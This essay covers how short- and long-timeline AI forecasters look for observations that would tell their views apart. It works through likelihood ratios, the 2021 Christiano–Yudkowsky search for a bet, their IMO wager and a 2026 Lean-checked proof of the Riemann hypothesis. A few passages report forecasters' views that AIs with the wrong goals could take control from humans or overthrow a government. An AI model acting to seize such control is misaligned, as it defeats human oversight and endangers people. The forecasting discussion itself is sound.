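# Why short- and long-timeline AI forecasters struggle to name observations that would separate them

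## What a timeline forecast says, and when an observation separates two of them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some high level of ability or influence. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans do. Some forecasters instead ask about transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters disagree about the date by decades. Since 2021, several have publicly looked for a bet, or at least an observation, that would show who is right. They have mostly struggled to name one, because people who expect AGI within a few years and those who expect it decades from now often make similar predictions for next year.

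### A date is short for a distribution

A forecaster who names a year for AGI is nearly always summarising a probability distribution over the years in which it might arrive. The named year is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

A median doesn't show how widely a forecast is spread. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, examines a probability curve from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. The curve forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As of early 2026, it peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. So one of the best-known proponents of short timelines left a one in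 ten chance that such AI was more than 25 years away. Ord complains that almost everybody who hears "four years" takes it to mean between three and five.

Disagreements between forecasters also look smaller when we compare their whole curves instead of only their medians. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra (then at the funder Open Philanthropy) and Ege Erdil (then at the research group Epoch) each estimated when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed at the time. Habryka's *AI Timelines* gives their medians as 4, 13 and 40 years. Ord points out that the three curves have much the same shape, stretched to different lengths, and overlap a good deal.

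Erdil, for example, gave even odds that the kind of model Cotra and Kokotajlo relied on captures most of what matters. These models estimate how much computing power AGI needs and when somebody will have it. He said that if he took them as right, he would more or less agree with Cotra. Read literally, this implies at least a 25% chance of AGI within 13 years, even though his median was 40 years.

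By late 2026, the earliest forecast dates were very close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone for research than on the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's forecast is slightly later. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

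Erdil's forecast has also moved, but his median for "full automation" is still 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus were in between in February 2026. They gave, on average, a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

The latest dates for AGI come from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, and the median superforecaster gives 2047. These years apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely. Without that condition, the experts' median would probably fall between 2050 and 2065. The panel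 answered in April and May, before the news that changed the AI Futures forecasts in November.

Some of this spread comes from different definitions. The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That is a different target from a superhuman AI researcher. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median for someone whose timeline is a few years long. Two forecasters who expect the same events can therefore give different years, so a search for a decisive observation has to start by checking that they are forecasting the same milestone.

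### How an event shifts the odds

Suppose a reader is trying to decide between two views, one with a short timeline and one with a long one, and each view gives a probability to some event. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second:

likelihood ratio = P(event, if the short view is right) ÷ P(event, if the long view is right)

To learn from the event, the reader multiplies the odds held beforehand (the prior odds) by the likelihood ratio to get the odds to hold afterwards (the posterior odds). Evidence is often easier to count in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 to 1 is one bit, 4 to 1 is two bits, and 8 to 1 is three.

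A reader who starts out thinking the long view three times as likely as the short one has prior odds of 1 to 3 on the short view, or a probability of 25%. The event has an 80% chance under the short view and a 20% chance under the long view, so seeing it happen gives a likelihood ratio of 4, or two bits of evidence. The odds become 4 to 3, and the reader's probability for the short view rises to 57%. If the event doesn't happen, the chances to compare are 20% and 80%, so the ratio is one quarter and the odds drop to 1 to 12, or about 8%.

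Now suppose both views give the event a 90% chance. The ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the reader stays at 25%. The reader also stays at 25% if the event doesn't happen, since 10% divided by 10% is also 1. The calculation doesn't depend on how impressive the event is. If an AI system proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century, and both camps had also given that a 90% chance, the proof wouldn't favor either view.

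This can easily happen with real forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* raises the possibility that someone with a long timeline expects the same scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, as someone with a short timeline. The person with the long timeline may simply think those scores are weak evidence of progress towards human-level AI. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Erdil differ in this way, so a high score that both of them expected does not help settle their disagreement.

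An observation separates two forecasts only if they gave it different probabilities, however surprising it was. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up attributable to AI. They acknowledge that even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than 4% to a speed-up that large by then, and they brought their dates forward sharply. But if a long-timeline forecaster had given it the same probability, the likelihood ratio between the two views would be 1, and the observation would not favour either model even if both forecasters moved their dates closer.

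Tadepalli (2026) makes a related objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He argues that people with long timelines usually doubt the step from AI that is superhuman at AI research to AI that beats experts at everything, because the data needed in other fields may be slow to collect. METR measured the automation of AI research, so on his account its report gives those people no reason to change their forecasts.

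That seems right for someone who already expected AI research to speed up and then reach a limit, but it is wrong for someone whose long timeline depended on AI research being hard to automate. The same report can provide zero bits of evidence against one long-timeline view and several against another, which is a good reason to write down the probabilities beforehand.

### What a question is worth before the answer comes in

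Anyone choosing a bet has to choose it before knowing how it will turn out, so what matters is the expected evidence, the average number of bits the question will yield. Call the short view's probability *p* and the long view's *q*. If the short view is in fact right, the question will on average yield

*p* × log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) × log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

bits in its favour. Swapping *p* and *q* gives the average in favour of the long view if that one is right. The result is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. In the table, a plus sign means that the answer favours the short view.

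| Short view | Long view | Bits if it happens | Bits if it doesn't | Expected bits, if the short view is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 80% | +0.17 | −1.00 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 40% | +0.58 | −0.58 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 1% | +3.32 | −0.14 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 20% | +1.32 | −0.68 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 20% | +2.00 | −2.00 | 1.20 |

The reader who started at odds of 1 to 3 would need slightly more than three bits of evidence to reach 3 to 1. About sixty questions of the 90-against-80 kind would supply that if they were independent, but questions about AI progress rarely are. If one good model release settles twenty benchmarks at once, those twenty answers are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty. The event in the 10-against-1 row would supply more than three bits if it happened, but nine times in ten it won't happen even if the short view is right, and the reader would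 learn almost nothing from its absence.

The 50-against-20 row closely matches a real disagreement. Patel describes the main disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026 as the chance before 2029 of an intelligence explosion, meaning a burst of AI-driven AI progress that ends with AIs more competent than any human expert. Erdil puts the chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. If Kokotajlo's figure were exactly 50%, the question would have an expected yield of about a third of a bit. Both men agreed that the gap was not huge. Forecasts more than a decade apart can differ this little on a question that closes in just over two years.

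### What makes an observation useful

An observation separates two timelines in practice only if the two sides give it clearly different probabilities, a judge can tell whether it happened, and it arrives well before AGI. The arithmetic above covers the first condition, but the other two cause at least as much trouble.

Operationalisation is forecasters' term for wording a claim so that a judge could settle it, and even careful forecasters get it wrong. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project graded the predictions in *AI 2027*. The biggest miss concerned how prominent AI would be in the public mind. The group thought AI was plainly more prominent than a year earlier, but its chosen survey showed no change, and it wondered whether it should have used a different one.

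Even a precise forecast can be hard to judge. Cotra defines full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress. No company is likely to run that experiment, so a judge would have to estimate the answer. Conditions attached to a forecast raise a similar problem. The AI Futures forecasts are now conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow it down, a judge could learn very little from a missed date about who had been right.

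An observation can only help people prepare if it comes before the AI they are preparing for, which rules out many of the questions on which people disagree most. Kokotajlo and Erdil give different probabilities to an intelligence explosion before 2029, and a judge could probably recognise one, but by then the AI whose arrival they disagree about would already exist. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until events are already happening, when it will be too late for all but the bluntest responses.

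### Disputes about when, how fast and how dangerous

People use "timelines" to refer to several different disputes. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six endpoints people may mean, including a system with particular capabilities, an impact in the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and everyone's death. Three kinds of dispute should be kept separate. A timeline dispute is about when AI will reach some level. A takeoff dispute is about how quickly AI then goes from modest to overwhelming effects. A risk dispute is about whether the outcome will be catastrophic.

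Kokotajlo makes each kind of claim in his conversation with Erdil. On timing, he thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. On takeoff, he thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot. On risk, he thinks humans will probably lose control to AIs with the wrong goals unless the companies slow down substantially. Erdil says he disagrees mainly about the acceleration. He doubts that AIs with a fixed amount of computing power could improve themselves through many rounds before the gains ran out, and this doubt about takeoff is a large part of why he expects full automation to come late. The two also disagree about how well very powerful AIs would treat people, and they could still disagree about that if they agreed on every date.

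Other forecasts combine the three into a single number. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, said that on the current trajectory there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. A critic who rejects that figure might doubt the date, the speed or how much power such a system would have, and a different observation would bear on each doubt.

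Views about timing and takeoff can move in opposite directions. In its August update, AI Futures shortened its timelines slightly. It also began to count the time it takes to train new models with improved methods, which lowered the probability it gave to a very fast takeoff.

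## Christiano and Yudkowsky search for a bet, 2021

When Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for a bet in the autumn of 2021, they disagreed mainly about takeoff. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first people to warn that AI could kill everyone. He and Christiano argued for weeks on the chat service Discord about what the world would look like shortly before AGI, and Ajeya Cotra kept trying to get them to bet. Both men expected AI to transform the world eventually and thought it could end very badly. Each thought the other reasoned poorly about the future, yet they struggled to find anything in the next few years that they expected to go differently.

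### What each man expected before AGI

Christiano had stated his view in terms of economic growth in a 2018 essay, predicting that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. His rough figure for growth in 2021 was 3% to 4%. So he expected growth to be far above historical rates for several years before it became explosive.

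Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already very valuable. Investors will then fund further work until the easy gains are gone. He agreed that technologies sometimes jump, but he thought the jumps mostly happen where few people are working, and he expected AI to be one of the most crowded fields by then. In a simple version of his picture, AI output doubles about once a year for several years. Then AIs take over the research from people, and the next two doublings take six months and then three.

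Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until everybody suddenly died, partly because he thought a tiny change in the design of self-improving AI could produce an enormous change in its output. He compared this to a nuclear pile, where raising the neutron multiplication factor from 0.999 to 1.001 turns a reaction that dies away into one that grows without limit. He also pointed to chimpanzees, which share nearly all of our brain machinery but have made no progress towards reaching the Moon.

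Yudkowsky also expected regulation and general sluggishness to keep useful but limited AI out of housing, medicine and much of the physical economy. He said that designing a vaccine already took a day and the rest of the wait was bureaucratic. An AGI strong enough to bypass governments wouldn't have to wait, so he expected its effects to arrive all at once.

Neither Christiano's view nor Yudkowsky's specifies when AGI will arrive. Someone could hold Christiano's view and expect AGI in 2030, or hold Yudkowsky's and expect it in 2060. Timelines still came up because Yudkowsky was more confident that powerful AI was close. He had bet the economist Bryan Caplan that the world would end by 2030. Cotra reasoned that such a large gap in timelines should produce some disagreement about the years before 2030. Yudkowsky replied that he would disagree with the superforecasters about the terminal phase,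 but he didn't think he knew much about the years before it.

### Growth, spending and salaries

Christiano suggested betting on whether world output, which statisticians already measure and publish, would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. He thought this was very likely. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to reach, and agreed that if AI clearly caused it, it would look like the start of what Christiano predicted. Yudkowsky only wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic year.

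The prediction of 10% growth failed as a bet because only Christiano could collect. He would win if the growth came, but if it didn't, he could say it was still on its way, and Yudkowsky wouldn't be proved right until the world ended. Christiano saw this and said that any formal version would need some way for Yudkowsky to win.

They then looked for an earlier observation by asking what could not happen before the four-year doubling. Christiano ruled out factories that build more factories in under two years, and automated researchers able to run the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human help. Yudkowsky thought self-building factories would come well after AGI. If Tesla were excitedly preparing to build a fully self-duplicating factory, he said, he would clearly be living in Christiano's world. But this only gave them another observation that would favor Christiano. They also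 considered a properly run Turing test, in which skilled judges try hard to tell an AI from a person. Christiano didn't expect an AI to pass before the four-year doubling, and Yudkowsky didn't expect one to pass before the end of the world, so the test couldn't separate their views.

Yudkowsky was able to give figures for spending on AI. He said he would start to be surprised if AGI cost more than a leading chip factory. Once spending on a single model passed $50 billion, he thought an onlooker should begin to lean slightly towards Christiano. He thought spending of $10 trillion would be much stronger evidence, perhaps 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own. That ratio would raise a reader's probability for Christiano's view from 25% to 87%.

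The $10 trillion figure began as Yudkowsky's guess at what Christiano was about to say. Christiano then estimated that the whole effort of building transformative AI, including chips, data centres and research, would cost about that much. He wasn't forecasting that anybody would spend it on one model, or that the money would be spent soon. Without a deadline, the fact that the largest model costs far less than $10 trillion isn't evidence against either forecaster.

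The salary test had the same weakness. Cotra had asked whether good hardware and software researchers would come to earn $20 million a year. Yudkowsky said that if ordinary, fairly good programmers earned that much, it would not contradict his models, but the world would have become stranger than he expected. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky gave a probability or a year.

Yudkowsky complained that questions about growth, spending and salaries gave Christiano's view ways to win but gave his own none. He wanted Christiano to name events that would make him worry that he was wrong. The complaint was fair about those questions, but Christiano did say he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI looked very smart but added little economic value, if the AI industry grew slowly, or if performance broke sharply from its usual relation to model size. He thought these would be really hard to turn into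 questions that a judge could settle.

### An innovation worth more than four times the compute

Christiano and Yudkowsky got further by discussing where progress in AI comes from. Christiano thought it came increasingly from larger models and many small improvements. He said he would be surprised if one clever innovation helped more than quadrupling spending on computing power, and that it would take a smaller jump to surprise him each year as the field became more crowded. Yudkowsky expected more big gains, and thought he was extremely likely to win a bet on Christiano's claim as worded.

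Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer, the 2017 network design on which large language models were built, would have counted. Christiano doubted it, then looked at the translation results in the original paper. He read them as showing that the transformer needed about 100 times less compute for English to German and about 10 times less for English to French. He admitted that this surprised him and was evidence against his view, but he kept the prediction because he thought improvements of that size were becoming rarer as research areas grew.

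An event of this kind could have favoured Yudkowsky, but he and Christiano had trouble agreeing on what counted as a single innovation. Christiano meant an idea that took little work compared with all the work already done on the problem. Yudkowsky described a hypothetical case in which 100 startups spend $10 billion in total and one of them finds a method ten times as efficient. He asked whether that idea had cost the $100 million spent by one startup or the full $10 billion. Christiano was willing to count it as an innovation.

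They also tried sorting possible changes to network architecture into large and small ones. Christiano noticed that, by Yudkowsky's standards, the field was already making large changes more than once a year. If both men agreed that large changes were this frequent, counting them couldn't separate their views. They needed to ask how much each change improved performance, which took them back to measuring compute.

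Translation looked like a good area for a test because many people already worked on it and it had established benchmarks. Christiano agreed that it would count significantly against his view if DeepMind beat Google Brain, which was a separate lab at the time, by a factor of ten in compute on translation the next year. This was the clearest test either man had offered, because it specified a task, a margin and a date.

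Yudkowsky tested it on an imaginary announcement from 2023. DeepMind releases a translator that is about as good as a person, with a chart showing that it beats the previous best system with one-twelfth of the compute. But the chart uses the best system from a year earlier, which lacked a training trick that the new one uses. Christiano wanted to know how good Google's own translator was by then, and whether the product's market was large relative to its development cost. He would accept live chat with a contractor in Indonesia as a real use, but that would make the factor of ten harder to measure.

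They also doubted that anybody would produce the data. A clean comparison requires someone to carefully train the old and new designs at similar scales, and Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that a company would do this for an expensive model. Christiano expected the evidence to be nearly always messier than in the transformer paper. So even if they had agreed on a number and a deadline, they would probably have argued about who had won.

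When Yudkowsky later asked for a forecast about translation in 2024, the two mostly agreed. Christiano's median forecast was that live translation would be about as good as an above-average bilingual person typing as fast as they could. Yudkowsky thought competition would then keep the business from being very profitable, and he correctly predicted that Christiano would say the same. Christiano suspected they still differed in how confident they were. He put more probability on Google winning with familiar methods, and thought Yudkowsky would spread his over more companies and stranger outcomes.

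### The Atari result

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about a new paper on EfficientZero, an AI system that learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. Yudkowsky thought that the result, if true, straightforwardly falsified Christiano's view of present-day AI. He regarded this kind of learning as the most AGI-like part of the field, and DeepMind had put substantial work into MuZero, the earlier system on which EfficientZero was based.

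Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that EfficientZero's scores were 2.7 or 2.8 times the previous best, which was a big improvement but not a crazy one. Yudkowsky said scores were the wrong unit, and he wanted to know how many more frames the older method would need to reach the same level. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed about four times as many for the more efficient version of MuZero.

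Christiano wasn't shocked by a fourfold improvement. He guessed that the field had improved roughly fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain fitted well enough. A small academic group, not MuZero, had held the record for learning from so little play, and Christiano thought an obvious combination of the group's method with MuZero's would already have beaten that record. He would have been more surprised if DeepMind had tried hard at this problem in 2020 and failed.

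Christiano treated the result as something he might have given a 10% chance, possibly more. He said Yudkowsky couldn't win much by pointing to isolated events like it. To gain from them, Yudkowsky would have to have given them more than 10%, leaving less probability for the 90% of cases in which nothing dramatic happened.

Suppose Yudkowsky had given such a jump a 20% chance. Seeing it would provide one bit of evidence in his favour. Each comparable result without a jump would provide 0.17 bits in Christiano's favour, so six of them would cancel out the jump. Yudkowsky gave no figure in advance, so there's no way to score the real event.

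Yudkowsky replied that if Christiano could discount EfficientZero because few people had worked on the problem, then AGI might also come from an area that few people had worked on. He asked whether Christiano's view depended on AGI coming from the mainstream of the field, and Christiano agreed that it depended on something like that. Christiano expected the work leading to transformative AI to attract far more investment than the language models of 2021, and he would accept that he was wrong if a major application came from a clever idea in an uncrowded area. They didn't find a bet in the EfficientZero result, but they did identify a crux of their disagreement, which was whether AGI would come from a crowded field.

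### Why they kept making the same forecast

Yudkowsky's explanation was that he and Christiano would both forecast the next few years as a good superforecaster would, by finding the current trend and extending it. Christiano said he planned to extrapolate trends everywhere. Yudkowsky said that if somebody showed him two years of data on a benchmark, he wouldn't necessarily expect the trend to break either.

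Yudkowsky described how he thought a negotiation would go. He would point out that AI systems were taking less and less time to get from human level to superhuman level at a task. Christiano would agree to bet on the same trend. Yudkowsky would protest that the trend was his, and that Christiano's view implied the time should stay constant. Christiano would laugh and say that he was allowed to follow trends too. Each man thought that the present world matched his own view, so each expected the other to make the odd predictions.

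Yudkowsky had a reason to expect benchmark trends to continue more reliably than other trends. Researchers aim at benchmarks, so scores can keep rising even if the underlying ability doesn't. He thought people's sense of a system's intelligence would be harder to fool, but also much harder to bet on.

Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upwards but couldn't say which ones, and he admitted that in 2015 he could not have picked out the board game Go. Cotra therefore proposed a bet that, in a basket of benchmarks, more than a certain number would run ahead of trend within two or three years. This seems the best of the bets they didn't make, because it matched what Yudkowsky claimed to know and would have been settled by about 2024. He agreed with it in principle but was pessimistic about settling what counted as a break and what odds to give. He also didn't want to put effort into learning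 to beat superforecasters in particular fields just to prove a point.

Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky spoke as though he were more uncertain than Christiano, even though he was more confident that powerful AGI would come soon. She thought this narrower forecast had to imply some strong prediction that Christiano would reject. Their discussion of Codex, the coding model that OpenAI released in 2021, shows why such a prediction was hard to find. Christiano expected its revenue to reach some starting level below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said that he wouldn't have the right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He offered to bet on anything except Christiano's exact path. Christiano wanted a figure with one of them above it and the other below, but Yudkowsky's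 forecast had no obvious midpoint to compare with such a figure.

Christiano responded by offering to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky chose. He suggested the revenue of language models, progress in robotics, wages, the size of various industries and the price of computing power. He expected to be right more often. He was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept saying events such as AlphaGo and GPT-3 surprised people who reasoned like Christiano. If that was true, Christiano said, Yudkowsky should be able to find a question about the future whose answer would surprise them again.

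Christiano argued that if he and Yudkowsky couldn't find a disagreement to bet on, neither could claim a better track record. They would agree about everything observable and disagree about AGI, which he called "fine and symmetrical". He was right about the track records, but that doesn't make the two views equally plausible. Readers would still have to judge the arguments about chimpanzees, nuclear piles and investment on their merits.

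Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed even about how to interpret AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Christiano estimated that Go programs had previously gained about 200 points a year on the Elo rating scale, and that DeepMind's later program AlphaZero stood about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounted to 16 years of normal progress in about five. After some corrections, he thought DeepMind had been around ten years ahead of schedule. But very few people had worked seriously on Go before, so he thought this was roughly what happens when a large company enters a neglected field. Yudkowsky thought that people can always find a trend line that makes the past look predictable. To bet on the next such jump, they would have had to agree beforehand on how crowded its field was.

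The exchange produced one bet, on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another candidate from mathematics never became a bet, but the event has since happened.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Yudkowsky was looking for something impressive that, on his view, AI could do before the economy changed much. He raised the example of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed and perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. A machine proof would make hardly any money, so he thought it had no particular place in Christiano's story about investment and growth.

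Christiano replied that he gave a one in three chance that an automated proof would come before a period of sustained world growth of at least 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky might say more than 90%. If Yudkowsky's figure were 90%, a proof that came first would favor his forecast by 1.4 bits, and fast growth that came first would favor Christiano's by 2.7 bits. Either man could have won such a bet, and it might well have been settled before AGI.

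But Yudkowsky wasn't at 90%. He explained that he was confident fast growth would not come before the end of the world, but much less sure that the proof would come before it. He gave the proof about 65% if AGI was relatively far off and 40% if it was coming within about five years, because faster progress made it less likely that anyone would get round to that problem.

Yudkowsky gave no figure for the question Christiano had actually asked. The 7% threshold seemed low to him, since world growth has changed before and might reach 7% over a long period without much help from AI. He wanted somebody to estimate that risk before he bet at 80% or 90%. He asked whether Christiano would accept the looser statement that a proof before big AI-driven growth sounded more like Yudkowsky's world than Christiano's. Christiano agreed only a little. He said a proof would not be very surprising, because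 formal mathematics might fall somewhere in the middle of the useful things AI could do, and 7% growth would come late enough to leave plenty of time for a proof first.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came five years later. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found it "working with Claude", the company's AI model (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). He released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent programs had checked the proof, and two tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved matched the statement of the hypothesis already in Lean's standard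 library.

World output has been growing at roughly 3% a year, well below a sustained 7%. The proof therefore came before that growth, and the remaining doubt is whether it was "automated". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a *Quanta Magazine* account of months of repeated work with Claude under Alpöge's expert guidance. The magazine contrasted this with 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Alpöge says that he guided the search, starting in a simpler setting and then moving to one where he thought two ideas could be combined, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026).

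A judge could reasonably say that a proof discovered in this way was not automated, which would leave Christiano's question open. Christiano and Yudkowsky never said how much human help they would allow. Still, whichever of them stood to win money would probably not have cared much about the distinction.

If we count the proof, we can estimate how strongly it supports Yudkowsky's view. He thought fast growth would probably never come before the end of the world, so his 40% to 65% can roughly stand in for the figure he wouldn't give. Compared with Christiano's one in three, that gives a likelihood ratio of 1.2 to 1.95 in Yudkowsky's favour, or about a quarter of a bit to just under one bit. A reader who had given his view of takeoff a 25% chance would now give it between 29% and 39%.

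Even this may be too generous. Yudkowsky worried that growth could reach 7% without AI, which would lower his figure. If that figure fell below one in three, the proof would count slightly for Christiano. Yudkowsky had also warned that the Riemann hypothesis might be unfairly easy for existing methods while large algorithmic gaps still separated them from AGI.

These numbers don't bear on the date of AGI, because Christiano and Yudkowsky were forecasting which of two events would come first. Neither gave a probability that the proof would arrive by 2026. A forecaster with a long timeline might have thought a proof by then far less likely than one with a short timeline did, and should now update accordingly, but they would need to have recorded that probability separately. The proof doesn't settle the original dispute about takeoff either. World output could still double over four years before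 it doubles in one, as Christiano predicted, or it could stay near its trend until AGI arrives.

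## The Mathematical Olympiad bet and what its result was worth

Christiano and Yudkowsky's argument in 2021 produced one bet, on whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Contestants write proofs for six problems over two days, and roughly the top 8% win gold. Christiano put the AI's chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Two AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won. It's less clear how much the result supports his wider views, because both men had thought a gold unlikely and neither had spent more than a few hours on the question.

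### How they found the disagreement

The bet began when a participant in the discussion mentioned that Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of meeting the IMO Grand Challenge by 2025. The challenge calls on AI researchers to build a system that wins gold. Yudkowsky thought the forecast was too low and doubled it to 16%. He said he was not predicting whether Christiano's estimate was below that.

Christiano's estimate was well below it. He had been at the Olympiad in 2008, and working from memory he first put the chance of a gold at 4%. He then went through the previous ten years' papers, imagining how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do on each. Gold looked unlikely in four years, tough but possible in four, and within reach in 2011 and 2015. He found he had underestimated how often four correct solutions out of six are enough for gold. He raised his estimate for a gold to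 8% and kept 4% as the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of the year.

Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) sets out the terms. The AI had to exist before the contest, keep to the contest's time limits and win gold in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Silver and bronze didn't count, since neither would have surprised him. The "hardest problem" was normally the sixth, but it was the third if the sixth was geometry, or if the sixth was algebra and the third was combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. He expected machines to solve most geometry and some algebra problems by routine methods, and wanted the kind of one-off problem he thought would be very hard for them.

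Readers found flaws in both questions. A former medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest said that a dedicated program might score 35 points out of 42 on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving its sixth problem. Another reader thought a computer was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold, because the organisers might choose an inequality that a computer could prove in one line. Christiano roughly estimated a 10% chance that such an inequality would be the hardest problem in one of the four years, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. Together these give 5%, already more than the 4% he had given the whole question. He kept the 4%, but said he might want to reword the question if Yudkowsky, who gave no figure, wanted to bet on it.

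The two men had also looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction of his own, but they found nothing clear-cut that would resolve before the end of the world. Christiano then offered a bet on four consecutive years of economic growth above 10% before 2045, which he thought 25% likely. He admitted that this bet had much the same flaw as his earlier one on growth.

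### What a gold medal could show

Christiano invited Yudkowsky to go above 16%. A higher figure would have earned Yudkowsky more if an AI won gold and cost him more if none did. After emailing him, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%, which fixes what each outcome was worth:

| Outcome | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Evidence, in bits | A reader who gave Yudkowsky's view 25% moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
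| Gold by 2025 | 16% | 8% | 1.00 for Yudkowsky | 40% |
| No gold by 2025 | 84% | 92% | 0.13 for Christiano | 23% |

A gold would supply exactly one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky, a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. Both men thought the other outcome was much more likely, and it would supply only about 0.13 bits for Christiano. If Yudkowsky's 16% was right, the expected evidence was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits in his favour. If Christiano's 8% was right, it was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits in Christiano's favour. Christiano said such updates were slow going and that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better.

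He also said how a gold would change his own views, which few forecasters do. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%, because a gold would suggest that powerful AI was at least technologically possible sooner. His probability of a hard (sudden) takeoff would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%, because a gold would also suggest that engineering effort and social factors limited the speed of takeoff more than slow, smooth scaling did.

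Raising the probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, so Christiano was treating a gold as one bit of evidence for it. Since he gave a gold 8% overall, he must have thought it about 13% likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and about 6% likely if it wasn't. Going from 30% to 50% on hard takeoff is 1.2 bits. To be consistent, he also had to lower both probabilities if 2025 ended without a gold, but only to about 24% for transformative AI by 2040 and 28% for hard takeoff. He didn't mention those changes, and they are small enough that he might not have noticed them.

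Christiano said the bet missed most of what he and Yudkowsky had been debating. It couldn't test whether trends continue, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. It couldn't test whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, the issue behind their argument over Atari games, because few people had invested in theorem proving. It was also weak evidence about whether investors would spend heavily on economically important uses of AI before AGI, since proving theorems wasn't one. The two men were even optimistic about similar methods. Christiano called the bet mostly just a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He said many other questions did bear on the larger issues, but he and Yudkowsky hadn't found one on which they disagreed.

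### "By the end of 2025"

Google's AlphaProof came close in 2024. Working with a separate geometry program, it solved four of the six problems, including the sixth, which almost no human contestant solved. Epoch AI (2025), in a preview of the next year's contest, describes AlphaProof's proof of the sixth problem as a long, tedious case-by-case analysis. But Christiano's rule counted the third problem as the hardest, because it was combinatorics and the sixth was algebra, and AlphaProof failed to solve the third. AlphaProof also took days instead of hours, and its score was only high enough for silver.

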